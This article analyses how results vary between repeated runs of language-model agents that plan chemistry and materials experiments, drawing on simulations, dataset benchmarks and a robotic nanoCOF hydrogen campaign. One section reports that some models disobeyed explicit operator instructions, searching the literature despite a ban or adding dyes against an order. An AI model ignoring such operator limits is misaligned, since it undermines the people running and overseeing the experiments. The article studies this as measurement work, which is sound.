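Material that researchers attach to the prompt can also change the spread. Deliberately bad hints raised the SD of o3 with BO from 2.9 to 7.0. But a narrower spread can partly reflect a mistake that the runs share. When Cissé and colleagues attached their own 2020 paper on the reaction, the SD for gpt-5 with BO fell from 4.2 to 1.5, the mean fell from 25.1 to 21.8, and no run reached the optimum. They suspect that the paper led the model to use too little salt.

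The spread disappeared in some sets of runs where the researchers attached the 1,027 laboratory results behind the simulation. All 20 runs of gpt-5.2 with BO reached 28.37, as did all 20 runs of o3 alone in batches of one. The attached file included the best mixture, so the models could have reached the same result by looking it up.

### Instructions that only some runs follow

Runs can also differ in whether the model follows instructions. To find out how much literature searches contributed, Cissé and colleagues used an attached PDF to tell gpt-5 not to consult the literature at any point. The model complied throughout in 10 of 20 runs and searched the literature in the other 10. The hydrogen rates were about the same in both groups. Based on logs they read, the researchers think misleading papers hurt the results about as much as useful ones helped.

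In another test they attached an "executive order" not to add dyes, which they said overrode any ideas from the literature. The order applied only to the language model's choices, since BO could not read it. They ran each model ten times with BO:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Runs that obeyed to the end | Mean best rate (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | medium | 10 of 10 | 24.8 (3.1) |
| gpt-5 | high | 10 of 10 | 26.6 (2.4) |
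| gemini-2.5-pro | high | 10 of 10 | 22.0 (2.6) |
| gemini-2.5-pro | medium | 9 of 10 | 17.2 (4.4) |
| o3 | medium | 2 of 10 | 23.4 (3.8) |
| o4-mini | medium | 0 of 10 | 17.4 (4.2) |

The gpt-5 model obeyed the dye order in all 20 runs but the ban on searching in only half. One possible reason is that the Liverpool software normally starts a run with a literature search and asks the model to summarise the results, so the ban conflicted with the rest of the set-up. Whether a model obeys one instruction is a poor guide to whether it will obey another. Ten successes in ten runs are also limited evidence that a model reliably obeys an instruction, because a model that disobeys in a quarter of runs would still obey in all ten about 6% of the time.

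Breaches of this kind are easy to find in a log without interpreting any of the reasoning. A forbidden search appears among the tool calls, and a forbidden dye in the proposed settings.

### How many runs are enough

Twenty runs per setting is a lot by the standards of this field, but it still leaves considerable uncertainty about the spread. If the results are normally distributed, with true standard deviation σ, and *n* runs give an estimate *s*, then (*n* − 1)*s*²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% interval for σ:

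s · √((n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s · √((n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

Here χ²₀.₉₇₅ and χ²₀.₀₂₅ are the values that a chi-square variable falls below 97.5% and 2.5% of the time.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 15 | 0.73 to 1.58 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 |

The true SD for o3 alone, estimated at 2.9, could therefore be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.2. Even the difference between o3's SD and gpt-5's 4.6 is of borderline significance (p ≈ 0.05). The intervals are probably too narrow for the hydrogen results, which are not normally distributed because they have a ceiling and a few very low runs.

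An operator may care more about how many runs it takes to find the optimum at least once. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With o3 alone in batches of ten, 9 of 20 runs succeeded, so the best estimate of *p* is 0.45. At that rate, five runs give about a 95% chance of finding the optimum. But 9 out of 20 is compatible with any *p* between about 0.23 and 0.68, so the number of runs needed for a 95% chance could be anywhere from 3 to 12.

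Five runs of 150 experiments add up to 750, and letting one run continue may take fewer experiments. Cissé and colleagues extended some runs without BO to 500 experiments. Two of them levelled off below 25 µmol/h after about 100 experiments, then reached the optimum at experiments 323 and 339. Two runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a run that looks stuck may still recover.

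Comparing two agents requires more runs than most studies include. In batches of ten, o3 reached the optimum nine times alone and four times with BO. Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.18, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance between two equally good agents. The means, 26.2 and 25.3, differ by only about one standard error. If the true success rates were 45% and 20%, a study would need about 55 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

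Some gaps are large enough to detect with 20 runs. In batches of ten, gpt-5 reached the optimum nine times with BO and once without it (p of about 0.008). In batches of one, o3 reached it 15 times alone and only twice with BO (p below 0.001). BO therefore appears to help gpt-5 in batches of ten and hurt o3 in batches of one. BO alone never reached the optimum in 20 runs of 150 experiments, but its true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

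### Separating the model from the starting data

In *Training-Free Active Learning Framework in Materials Science with Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Espinosa Castañeda and colleagues at the University of Toronto tried to separate the model's own variability from the effect of the starting data.

The simulated campaigns used four sets of completed experiments, on the strength of steels, the conductivity of polymer and carbon-nanotube films, the stability of perovskites (a class of crystals), and the stiffness of porous membranes. Each run began with one randomly chosen experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sampled at temperature 0, then proposed another, and a separate model matched the proposal to the most similar experiment in the dataset and returned its measured result. This repeated until the run reached the best experiment in the set, and the outcome was the number of experiments that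 took.

Wang and colleagues compared five runs with seed 42, which all began from the same experiment, with runs from five different seeds, 38 to 42. The spread was similar in both groups, and they conclude that most of the variability comes from the model rather than the starting data. In the variance formula given earlier, the repeats at one seed estimate the variance within a starting set and the runs from different seeds estimate the total variance, so if the two are equal, the starting data contribute nothing to the total.

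Five runs per group are too few to establish this. If the data are normally distributed, the true ratio of the two variances could be up to 9.6 times larger or smaller than the observed ratio. Even if the observed variances were equal, the starting data could account for as much as 90% of the total. Seed 42 may also be unusual, and starting data from a single experiment have little opportunity to affect the results. The study does clearly show that runs at temperature 0 from the same starting data can take different numbers of experiments. Longer prompts, which described each experiment in prose, generally produced more spread than short lists of settings.

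Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about how the model's variability compares with that of conventional machine learning. In the abstract, they put it within the typical range. In the results section, they call it greater than conventional models generally show, though still acceptable. A few pages later, they describe it as comparable.

The later comparison favors the language model because the range Wang and colleagues give for the conventional methods includes variation from tuning as well as from random seeds. They combined five seeds with different values, from 0 to 5, of a tuning parameter α, which does the same job as β in the upper confidence bound. An operator who repeats a campaign would normally keep α fixed, which would remove the part of the spread that comes from changing it. Wang and colleagues also point out that final performance was consistently high, but every run continued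 until it found the best experiment, so the final results could hardly have differed.

### Benchmark studies from 2026

Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) made a fairer comparison with BO in *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*. They also searched sets of completed experiments, but their version of BO scores each candidate by its expected improvement on the best result so far, which requires no parameter like α. They ran each method from 25 different starting points, with the language models at temperature 0 and reasoning mode off. The table gives the number of experiments needed to find the best material, as mean ± SD, for two of the five models they tested. Kerr rotation and coercivity are magnetic properties of metal films, and electrostrain is how much a ceramic deforms in an electric field.

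| Method | Kerr rotation (921 candidates) | Coercivity (921) | Steel strength (312) | Electrostrain (81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 462 ± 262 | 448 ± 270 | 159 ± 91 | 40 ± 23 |
| BO | 8 ± 3 | 92 ± 63 | 43 ± 27 | 18 ± 15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 ± 17 | 210 ± 134 | 44 ± 23 | 14 ± 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 111 ± 85 | 236 ± 211 | 88 ± 52 | 14 ± 10 |

On steel strength, a dataset that the Toronto group also used, Gemma was about as fast and as consistent as BO. On Kerr rotation, both language models were much slower and more variable. Slower methods tend to have larger SDs, so dividing the SD by the mean makes the methods easier to compare. By that measure, BO was the most consistent of the three methods on Kerr rotation but the least consistent on steel strength and electrostrain, so the language models were not always more variable than BO here.

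Some of the variation came from how the software presented the candidates. It shuffled the list on every turn, and DeepSeek mostly picked from near the top. On steel strength, it almost never chose anything beyond the first 100 positions, so the shuffle largely determined which materials it would consider. Demir and colleagues also tried a knockout format that showed the model at most 20 candidates at a time. This cut DeepSeek's result on Kerr rotation from 111 ± 85 to 17 ± 6. On coercivity, the same change raised the result for another model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 195 ± 114 to 469 ± 51, making its runs more consistent but slightly slower than random choice.

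*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models on seven datasets, including ones on proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts. It used 15 seeds for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, and reports that the mean and variance had converged by then. But a running estimate can stop changing without being accurate, and after 15 runs the true SD could still be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.58 times the estimate. The seeds also changed the order of the options in the prompt and, in some conditions, their labels, so the spread reflects those changes as well as the model's sampling.

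To measure the value of chemical knowledge, Akke and colleagues compared prompts that named the real chemicals with prompts that disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars and trees. The knowledge was worth about one batch of experiments (95% interval −0.21 to 2.58 batches), a benefit they describe as highly variable. The interval reflects variation across datasets and models as well as seeds, so its width does not measure how much two runs of the same agent would differ.

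Their study does suggest why runs that diverge might stay apart. Another language model inferred from the reasoning traces which options the models believed were best. These inferred beliefs shifted about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. The models also tended to propose experiments close to those already in their history. If two runs had different first batches, the models could therefore form different beliefs early and then keep searching in different places.

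In *AutoEnergyDesign*, Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti (2026) come closer to isolating the model's own variability. Their agent chooses and sizes the heating, cooling and power equipment for an office building in southern Italy to reduce its cost over 25 years. Every run starts from the same configuration file and instructions, so runs with a given model differ only because of the model's sampling. They ran the agent ten times with each of three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5), with 50 simulations per run.

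With each model, the agent's best design cost about €3.53 million. Runs that came within 1% of the best design in the study needed a median of 18 to 27.5 simulations to get there, depending on the model. An evolutionary search that made random changes but used the same rule for accepting them needed a median of 192. The rule may help limit differences between runs, because the software undoes any change that fails to reduce the cost. It cannot prevent every difference, though, and one of the 30 sessions ended after 36 experiments instead of 51 for no stated reason. Buonanno and colleagues include the initial configuration in both counts.

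### What simulation cannot show

These simulations leave out measurement noise, so two real runs may differ more than two simulated ones. They also leave out blocked tubes, degraded chemicals and failed measurements, any of which can remove a result that the agent would have used.

The Liverpool simulation is a Gaussian process that the group fitted to its 1,027 laboratory results. The group had tested the best mixture, but the model estimates the rates for most of the others. If the real surface has more separate peaks than the fitted one, real runs could get stuck in more places and their results would spread more widely.

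Studies that search completed experiments have a different limitation, because the agent can only obtain results already in the dataset. Demir and colleagues note that their largest set has 921 candidates, whereas the Liverpool search space has about 98 million feasible mixtures. Any two runs in a small set will eventually find the same best entry, but in a much larger space they may never propose the same experiment.

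The models may also have seen some of these datasets in training, which would make runs agree more than they would on a new problem. Akke and colleagues removed a perovskite dataset from their main results because the models showed strong signs of having memorised it. Memorisation is less of a risk with the Toronto membrane data, which were previously unpublished.

Finally, the Liverpool group could count how many runs reached the optimum only because they knew their simulation's maximum. A chemist working on a new reaction doesn't know the maximum, so if a run levels off at 24 µmol/h, the chemist cannot tell from that run alone whether another would have reached 28.

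## Restarting a real laboratory campaign twenty times

Repeating a whole laboratory campaign twenty times would take months, but asking the model to propose the same batch twenty times requires only model calls. The Liverpool group did this at two points in the campaign reported in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), where OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose mixtures for a robot to make and test. The group also had a team of chemists take over from the same data and compared the results.

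### The campaign

The aim was again to produce hydrogen from water under light, but with different catalysts and many more ingredients. The model could choose from 25:

- Thirteen liquids. Four were suspensions of nanoCOFs, tiny particles of porous organic polymer that absorb light. The others were a platinum salt that helps hydrogen form, three electron donors (including ascorbic acid, or vitamin C), three surfactants (including SDS), an acid and a base.
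- Twelve powders, all inorganic semiconductors such as titanium dioxide.

A mixture could contain up to ten ingredients, with at most 5 mL of liquid and 10 mg of powder. Each batch held 16 mixtures. A mobile robot carried the vials between stations that filled them, sealed them, illuminated them and measured the hydrogen. The researchers also gave the model ten files, including a key paper on nanoCOFs and measurements of the materials.

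| Phase | Batches | Who chose the mixtures | Time under light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–20 | GPT-5.1 | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 21–23 | GPT-5.1 | 15 minutes |
| 3a | 24–33 | Four chemists | 15 minutes |
| 3b1 | 24–33 | GPT-5.1 | 15 minutes |
| 3b2 | 30–33, after sharing 24–29 with 3b1 | GPT-5.1 with a new prompt | 15 minutes |
| 3c | 24–33 | GPT-5.1 with an adapted prompt and human monitoring | 15 minutes |

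Phase 2 was necessary because the hydrogen detector saturated at about 60 µmol/h, which hid the differences between the best mixtures. The researchers cut the time under light to a quarter and told the model to use three batches to remeasure its best mixtures. Every Phase 3 branch then started from the same 368 experiments.

### The chemists' branch

The four chemists logged about 35 person-hours of reading, discussion and planning for their 160 experiments. They built the first six batches around ten hypotheses and tested most mixtures in triplicate. The first hypothesis was that SDS, which had helped nanoCOF2, might also help the other three nanoCOFs. Later batches focused on nanoCOF4, blends of nanoCOF2 and nanoCOF4, and higher doses of platinum. The chemists used the entire last batch to remeasure their three best mixtures.

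Afterwards, the group measured the best mixture from each branch 15 times:

| Source of the mixture | Mean rate (µmol/h) | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists (3a) | 126 | 8 |
| Model (3b1 and 3b2) | 117 | 17 |
| Model (3c) | 103 | 15 |

For comparison, the best Phase 1 mixture averaged 93 µmol/h over five repeats in a separate test. The chemists' mixture was clearly better than the one from 3c. The chemists' advantage over the other model mixture is less certain, because a difference of 9 with these SDs gives p of about 0.08.

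These measurements compare mixtures, and repeating a mixture 15 times doesn't repeat the campaign. The chemists ran only one branch, and another team, or the same team starting again, might have reached a different result. The chemists also had information that the model lacked, such as changes in how some mixtures looked, which they chose not to share with it.

The two model results differ by 14 µmol/h (p ≈ 0.02), which is more than the gap between the chemists and the better model branch. This is the closest the campaign comes to comparing two long runs from the same starting point. But the difference can't be attributed to run-to-run variability alone, because the prompts differed and the operators restarted four batches of 3c after the model's analysis failed.

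Branches 3b1 and 3b2 agreed on the best mixture, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. They shared six of their ten batches, so the mixture may have come from those shared batches in both cases.

### Noise in the laboratory

The experiment is also noisy, with SDs in the table of 6% to 15% of the mean for repeated measurements of the same mixture. If a mixture's true rate is 117 µmol/h and the SD is 17, about one reading in six will be 134 or higher.

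Yeow and colleagues therefore prompted the model to look for noise and repeat experiments where necessary. As a result, the model tested only 75 different mixtures in the 160 experiments of 3b2 and 64 in 3c, while the chemists tested 88.

The robot's dispensing also added some variation. It dispensed 99.6% of liquid doses to within half a step (0.125 mL), but 40 of its 143 powder doses were wrong by at least a full step (0.2 mg). Two runs that proposed the same powder mixture could therefore have received results for noticeably different vials. This probably had little effect on the campaign, since most mixtures contained no powder.

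### How the restarts worked

Opsight, the group's software, saves the full state of a campaign after each batch, including the results, the model's comments and hypotheses, the attached files and the instructions. An operator can copy that state and let the copy continue as a separate campaign. Yeow and colleagues made three sets of 20 restarts:

| Set | Attached files | History | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
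| Batch 1 without files | None | None | 20 × 16 = 320 |
| Batch 1 with files | Ten | None | 20 × 16 = 320 |
| Batch 24 | Ten | Batches 1–23 | 20 × 16 = 320 |

Each restart proposed one batch and stopped. The robot did not make the mixtures, so no restart received results of its own.

The researchers held the model, its reasoning effort, the experiment card and the batch size constant, and attribute all the variation within a set to sampling in GPT-5.1. The model's access to web search may also have contributed, because the same query can return different results at different times. The server effects described earlier may have contributed too, since they also apply to closed models like this one.

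### Measuring the distance between restarts

To compare two restarts, the researchers treated each mixture as a point in a space with 25 dimensions, one per ingredient. They averaged the 16 points in a batch to find its centre, or centroid, and measured the straight-line distance between the centroids of two restarts:

d(a, b) = √( Σ_k (c_ak − c_bk)² )

Here c_ak is the normalised average amount of ingredient *k* in restart *a*. If the normalisation puts each ingredient's allowed range on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.05 is equivalent to changing the average dose of one liquid by 0.25 mL, the smallest step the model could propose.

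| Set | Mean distance between restarts | Mean distance from the real batch to the restarts (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 without files | 0.28 | 0.26 (0.12–0.44) |
| Batch 1 with files | 0.18 | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) |
| Batch 24 | 0.07 | 0.05 (0.03–0.14) |

On that scale, the distance between two restarts would equal a change in one liquid of 1.4 mL in the first set, 0.9 mL in the second and 0.35 mL in the third. The files brought the restarts closer together, and the 23 batches of history did so even more.

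The last column shows that the real batches 1 and 24 were not unusual, since each was about as close to the restarts as the restarts were to each other. Batch 24 was typical of what the model proposes after this particular history, but the history itself could be unusual, so we can't tell whether the campaign as a whole was typical.

Two batches can have the same centroid (average) without sharing a single mixture, so the researchers also compared individual mixtures. On average, two mixtures from different restarts were only 15%, 12% and 6% farther apart than two from the same restart (in the order of the table). The researchers conclude that the restarts overlap heavily.

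Those percentages make the differences between restarts look smaller than they are, because it is squared distances that add up. For root-mean-square distances:

(distance between restarts)² ≈ (distance within a restart)² + (shift between their centres)²

If the average distance between mixtures is 1 within a restart and 1.15 between restarts, the shift between the centres is √(1.15² − 1), or about 0.57, which is more than half the distance between two mixtures from the same batch. For batch 24, the same calculation with 1.06 gives about 0.35. These figures are approximate because the researchers averaged plain distances instead of squared ones.

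By this relative measure, the restarts at batch 24 were about 60% as far apart as those at batch 1 without files. The absolute distance fell by three quarters, from 0.28 to 0.07. Much of the apparent gain in agreement therefore came from each batch covering a smaller region, which automatically brings the batches closer together.

### Measuring diversity with the Vendi score

The second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many really different mixtures a set contains. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of mixtures. Dividing the table by the number of mixtures and taking its eigenvalues λ_i, which add up to 1, gives:

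Vendi score = exp( −Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i )

Sixteen identical mixtures score 1, and sixteen with no similarity to one another score 16. Twelve copies of one mixture and four of a completely different one score about 1.75, rather than 2, because the two groups are unequal in size. Yeow and colleagues used cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the proportions of the ingredients and less on the total amount.

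| Set | Score for all 320 proposals | Median score for one restart |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 without files | 9.3 | 4.55 |
| Batch 1 with files | 5.8 | 3.43 |

The files made the proposals less diverse, both overall and within a typical restart. To test the within-restart difference, the researchers shuffled the "with files" and "without files" labels among the 40 restarts 10,000 times. A gap as large as the real one appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the shuffles.

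Without files, the 20 restarts together had about twice the diversity of a typical single restart, and with files about 1.7 times. A laboratory that started once without files would therefore see roughly half the range of ideas that the same model could produce. The comparison is rough because a set of 320 mixtures can reach a higher diversity score than a set of 16.

### Finding a paper, or missing it

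The researchers read the 40 logs from batch 1 to find out why the restarts differed. The most important document was a 2024 paper on hydrogen production with nanoCOFs. The model identified this paper and relied heavily on it in all 20 restarts with the files attached. In the 20 restarts without the files, it had to search for the paper and found it in only 5.

Restarts that missed the nanoCOF paper relied on studies of bulk COFs, which use about 2 to 10 mg of material. The model tried to match those amounts, but even a vial filled with 5 mL of the most concentrated nanoCOF suspension would contain only about 0.45 mg. Aiming for the bulk amounts led it to use a higher dose of nanoCOF than in the restarts with files. The bulk studies also led the model to favour nanoCOF2 and nanoCOF4, which contain a chemical group that had worked well in bulk COFs. When it had the nanoCOF paper, it tended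 to test all four nanoCOFs.

SDS is the clearest example of how the literature affected the choice of ingredients. The model proposed SDS at least once in 14 of 20 restarts with files and in 4 of 20 without (p ≈ 0.004). In half of the restarts without files, the model found a different paper, which reported that SDS greatly reduced hydrogen production in a similar system. None of the restarts with files used that paper. In this campaign, however, SDS helped, and the best mixtures from both the model and the chemists contained it.

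A search can therefore make two runs diverge before either has done an experiment. A small difference in the wording of a query, or in which result the model opens, may put a different paper into the prompt, where it can influence every later choice. A reader can easily see this by comparing the tool calls in several logs. With only one log, a chemist might read that SDS is harmful, check the cited paper and find the argument convincing. Unless the chemist already knew the nanoCOF paper, they could not tell from that log that another run had found better evidence for the opposite choice.

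Retrieval does not account for all the variation. All 20 restarts with files had the nanoCOF paper, but their average distance was still 0.18, and six of them proposed no SDS while one put it in every mixture. The comparison also cannot isolate the paper's effect, because the researchers removed all ten files together. The model used the attached measurements of particle size and surface charge to justify SDS, so those measurements may have mattered too. It would be useful to check whether the four restarts that proposed SDS without files were among the five that found the paper.

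### Agreement inherited from a shared history

The best mixture in Phase 1 combined nanoCOF2, ascorbic acid, the platinum salt and SDS. The table shows how many of the 320 proposals in each set used that combination or a close variant, regardless of the amounts. All four rows include ascorbic acid, the platinum salt and SDS, and differ only in the nanoCOFs.

| NanoCOF in the mixture | Batch 1 without files | Batch 1 with files | Batch 24 |
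|---|---|---|---|
| nanoCOF2 (best in Phase 1) | 1 | 2 | 194 |
| Any one of the four | 1 | 15 | 200 |
| nanoCOF4 (chemists' best) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| nanoCOF2 and nanoCOF4 (model's best) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With the files attached, the winning combination appeared in only 2 of the 320 opening proposals, both from the same restart. By batch 24, all 20 restarts proposed it, and it made up 61% of the mixtures. An operator who saw only the batch 24 restarts might conclude that the model reliably arrives at this combination.

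That conclusion would be premature because the 20 restarts share one history, made up of the same 368 results and everything the model had written about them. One run discovered the recipe, and the 20 restarts copied from that run judged it to be good. The earlier split of the variance applies here, with the history before batch 24 in place of the starting data. Restarting one campaign at batch 24 estimates the variation within one history but not the variation between histories.

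Results could vary much more between campaigns with different histories than between restarts of the same campaign. Suppose half of all campaigns reveal the benefit of SDS in Phase 1 and then include it in 90% of their batch 24 mixtures, while the other half do not and include it in 10%. Restarts from any one campaign would use SDS at similar rates, but two independent campaigns would have a 50% chance of differing by 80 percentage points.

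Alternatively, most campaigns might have found SDS. With the files attached, 14 of 20 restarts included it in the first batch, and the other six would have had 19 more batches in which to try it. The real run was varying the SDS dose by batch 8. If the benefit is large and easy to detect, different histories could lead to the same recipe, as they often did in the group's simulations. The restarts are compatible with either possibility.

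The chemists' result suggests that a shared history can also lead every restart to overlook the same option. Their best mixture used nanoCOF4 in place of nanoCOF2, with ascorbic acid, platinum and SDS. At batch 24, only 2 of the model's 320 proposals used that combination, even though the prompt asked for large improvements "rather than optimising too narrowly around the current maximum". The chemists had inherited the same 368 results but planned to test SDS with each of the other three nanoCOFs in their opening batches, so the history did not force anyone to stay with nanoCOF2. An operator who took the agreement among the 20 restarts as a sign that the choice was right would have counted it as evidence against the better option.

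### What would measure whole-campaign divergence

The direct way to measure run-to-run variability is to run complete campaigns from the beginning, each with its own results. A campaign of 33 batches takes 528 experiments, so 20 campaigns would take 10,560. According to Chemistry World, an earlier Liverpool robot performed 688 reactions in eight days. At that rate, 20 campaigns would take about four months of continuous work. Each campaign's best mixture would also need repeat measurements because the measurements are noisy.

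Simulation would be cheaper than repeating the laboratory work. The 912 experiments in the new campaign could support a statistical model like the one Cissé and colleagues used, but they cover the chemicals very unevenly. Ascorbic acid appears in 894 of them and SDS in 779, but the acid HCl appears in only 7 and nanoCOF1 in 20. Simulated results would therefore be fairly accurate for runs that followed the original path, but would be guesses for runs that went elsewhere, which are the runs that matter most for measuring divergence.

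A third option is to branch the real campaign early. A laboratory could take four different opening batches from the restarts, run each as a separate campaign for ten batches, and then restart each campaign 20 times at batch 11. This would estimate the variation within a history, from the spread among restarts of one campaign, and between histories, from the differences between the four campaigns. It would take 640 experiments, or about eight days at the earlier robot's rate, plus 80 sets of model calls. Four histories would give only a rough estimate, since the true SD between them could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one. But they could reveal a large difference, such as SDS being in the recipe one campaign settles on but never being tested in another.

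## What experts found when they read the logs

A laboratory that runs one campaign has only one log to check if the result is disappointing. Several groups have read such logs closely and published what they found. Their accounts are like medical case reports, in which a doctor describes one patient and proposes a cause. A case report can reveal a problem nobody had noticed, but it can't show how common it is or prove the proposed cause.

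### Four poor runs in simulation

Cissé and colleagues read the logs to find out why some simulated runs had finished well below others with the same settings. The table shows four of these runs, with hydrogen results in µmol/h and the pétanque result as a score out of 100.

| Run | Agent and task | Final result | Mean (SD) of all 20 runs | Fault that the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
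| (i) | gemini-2.5-flash with BO, hydrogen | 9.25 | 20.7 (4.9) | Badly formatted output, so random points replaced the planned start |
| (ii) | gpt-5 with BO, hydrogen | 12.77 | 25.1 (4.2) | A wrong conclusion that base is harmful |
| (v) | o4-mini with BO, pétanque | 47.2 | 94.1 (11.7) | Hypotheses too vague to help |
| (viii) | o3 with BO and helpful hints, hydrogen | not given | 25.8 (4.4) | A software bug that dropped the hints |

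In run (i), the model had a reasonable plan but failed several times to write its opening mixtures in a format the software could read, so Opsight substituted random mixtures for the first 50 experiments. The model eventually found that dyes and surfactants don't help, but by then it had used up the budget.

The opening was random, but that may not fully explain the low result. In the fixed-start test described earlier, o3 also began from 50 unpromising mixtures and still averaged 24.6. Gemini may be worse at recovering from a bad start, and Cissé and colleagues describe its later hypotheses as too weak to compensate for one. Separating the two explanations would take several Gemini runs with random openings.

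Run (viii) also had a software fault. Opsight failed to retrieve a list of helpful hints the researchers had attached, and they say this explains the run's lower performance. Yet the 20 runs that never had any hints averaged 25.3, only 0.5 less than the runs with them. The hints mainly helped at the start, raising the average after 25 experiments from 10.5 to 18.0. The SD among the 20 hinted runs was only 1.2 at that point, too small for any of them, including run (viii), to have been below about 13. Run (viii) therefore started better than a typical run without hints, and something else probably held it back later.

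The fault in run (ii) was in the chemistry. Before its first experiment, the model read several papers and predicted that the best mixture would be close to neutral, with a dye, little salt and a small amount of the surfactant PVP. It tried dyes in the early batches. After two batches of BO brought no improvement, it gave up on dyes and tested PVP, which also lowers the rate. In batch 11 it wrote a plan to avoid "dyes/base/salt/surfactant".

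The plan correctly excluded dyes and surfactants, which lower the rate, but it also excluded bases and salt, and the best mixture contains both bases and 1 mL of salt solution. Cissé and colleagues could tell the good exclusions from the bad ones because they had built the simulation from their own laboratory results. A chemist new to the reaction might have questioned excluding bases, since they make cysteine a better electron donor, but would have had less reason to question excluding salt.

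Later batches returned to base, and the researchers conclude that the early emphasis on dyes and the avoidance of base left too few experiments to recover. This is hard to judge because the run had already used 100 of its 150 experiments by batch 11, so the plan can't explain slow progress before then unless the model had been avoiding base for some time. Early dye tests were also common in other runs. When the group deliberately gave o3 bad hints, including one to add dyes, its average with BO fell from 25.3 to 20.8, but 4 of 20 runs still reached the optimum. Run (ii) fell more than 12 µmol/h short of its average, so a bad opening idea probably explains only part of the shortfall.

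In run (v), o4-mini's hypotheses included "Slow, high arcs with moderate spin create long flight for pinpoint landings". For the same task, o3 specified a pitch of 35–40°, a speed of 25–30 m/s and a spin of about 2,000 revolutions per minute. Cissé and colleagues take the difference as a sign of limited reasoning in o4-mini. But the other 19 o4-mini runs averaged 96.6, so a general weakness of the model can't explain why run (v) scored 47. It would help to know whether the hypotheses in those 19 runs were more precise.

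Another hypothesis in run (v) contains a clearer error, which the paper doesn't mention. The model wrote that backspin creates a downward force near the target, but backspin pushes a forward-moving ball upwards, which is why it lengthens a golf shot. A reader who knew some physics could have rejected the hypothesis before the first throw.

### A mismatch in a successful run

The o3 run that tested the two bases together reached the maximum rate in experiment 127. The successful entry was called "P10 mass sweep" (P10 is the polymer catalyst). The model's rationale was to "fine-tune catalyst loading around 3.8–4.0 mg under best chemical environment", and it reported high confidence. It proposed two mixtures, one with 3.6 mg of catalyst and one with 4.0 mg, each containing 1.0 mL of cysteine, 1.0 mL of salt and 0.75 mL of each base.

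A chemist would accept that adding catalyst helps until the particles start to block and scatter the light, so the best amount should be somewhere in the middle. But the rationale doesn't include any mechanism, so there is little to check.

A reader would need the results table to check it against the data. The table would have to show that the combination of liquids described as the "best chemical environment" had given the best results so far, and that earlier results pointed to 3.8–4.0 mg.

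The proposal doesn't quite follow from the rationale. The 3.6 mg mixture is outside the stated range, and there is no mixture at 3.8 mg, though the model could have used that amount. Only the amount of catalyst differs between the two mixtures, so the comparison isolates its effect, but two points can't locate a peak. If 4.0 mg does better than 3.6 mg, the best amount could still be 3.8 mg, 4.0 mg or more. "Around 3.8–4.0" could be read loosely to include 3.6, but anyone can spot the discrepancy by comparing the rationale with the amounts, without knowing any chemistry.

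The mismatch did no harm here. The 4.0 mg mixture gave 28.37 µmol/h, and in another run 3.8 mg with what appear to be the same liquids gave 28.3. Rejecting every entry whose numbers didn't match its rationale would have excluded the best mixture in the simulation. A mismatch is a good reason to ask the model for a correction, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the experiment will work.

### The platinum error

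In the laboratory campaign on nanoCOFs, the light-absorbing polymer particles, the model made an error with a more predictable effect. It had to decide how much platinum to add, and a paper it relied on recommended at least 15% of the nanoCOF's weight. The robot's stock solution contained 0.0072 mg/mL of a platinum salt, H2PtCl6, but the model often calculated the dose as if the salt were pure platinum.

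Yeow and colleagues put the platinum content of the salt at about 40% by mass. That is close to the value for the salt's usual crystals, which contain water. The formula H2PtCl6 on its own gives 195.1/409.8, or 48%. The difference matters less than the model's mistake, as one mixture from the first batch shows. It had 0.25 mL of nanoCOF1 at 0.0686 mg/mL and 0.5 mL of the platinum solution:

- nanoCOF1: 0.25 × 0.0686 = 0.0172 mg
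- platinum salt: 0.5 × 0.0072 = 0.0036 mg

| Assumed platinum content of the salt | Platinum in the vial (mg) | Platinum as a share of nanoCOF weight | Solution needed to reach 15% (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the model's error) | 0.0036 | 21% | 0.36 |
| 48% | 0.0017 | 10% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.0014 | 8% | 0.89 |

The error makes the mixture appear comfortably above the recommended 15% when it is well below. The model overestimated how much platinum was present and so added too little, although the supplement describes it as underestimating the platinum loading.

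To see whether the real campaign had been unlucky, the researchers looked for the same error in the 20 restarts of batch 1 that had the files attached. The model attempted a platinum calculation in seven of them and made the error in most of those. This is better evidence than the readings of poor runs, because the restarts had no results that readers could have used to choose logs. The sample is small, and the 13 restarts without a calculation don't show whether the model would have got it right.

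More platinum did help. After the switch to 15 minutes of light, the model's better mixtures used 1.25 mL of the solution, and the chemists used their final batch to test mixtures with 1.5 to 2.0 mL. The early error may therefore have slowed the model, though it still moved to higher doses based on the results. Nobody reran the campaign with the correct figure to measure the difference.

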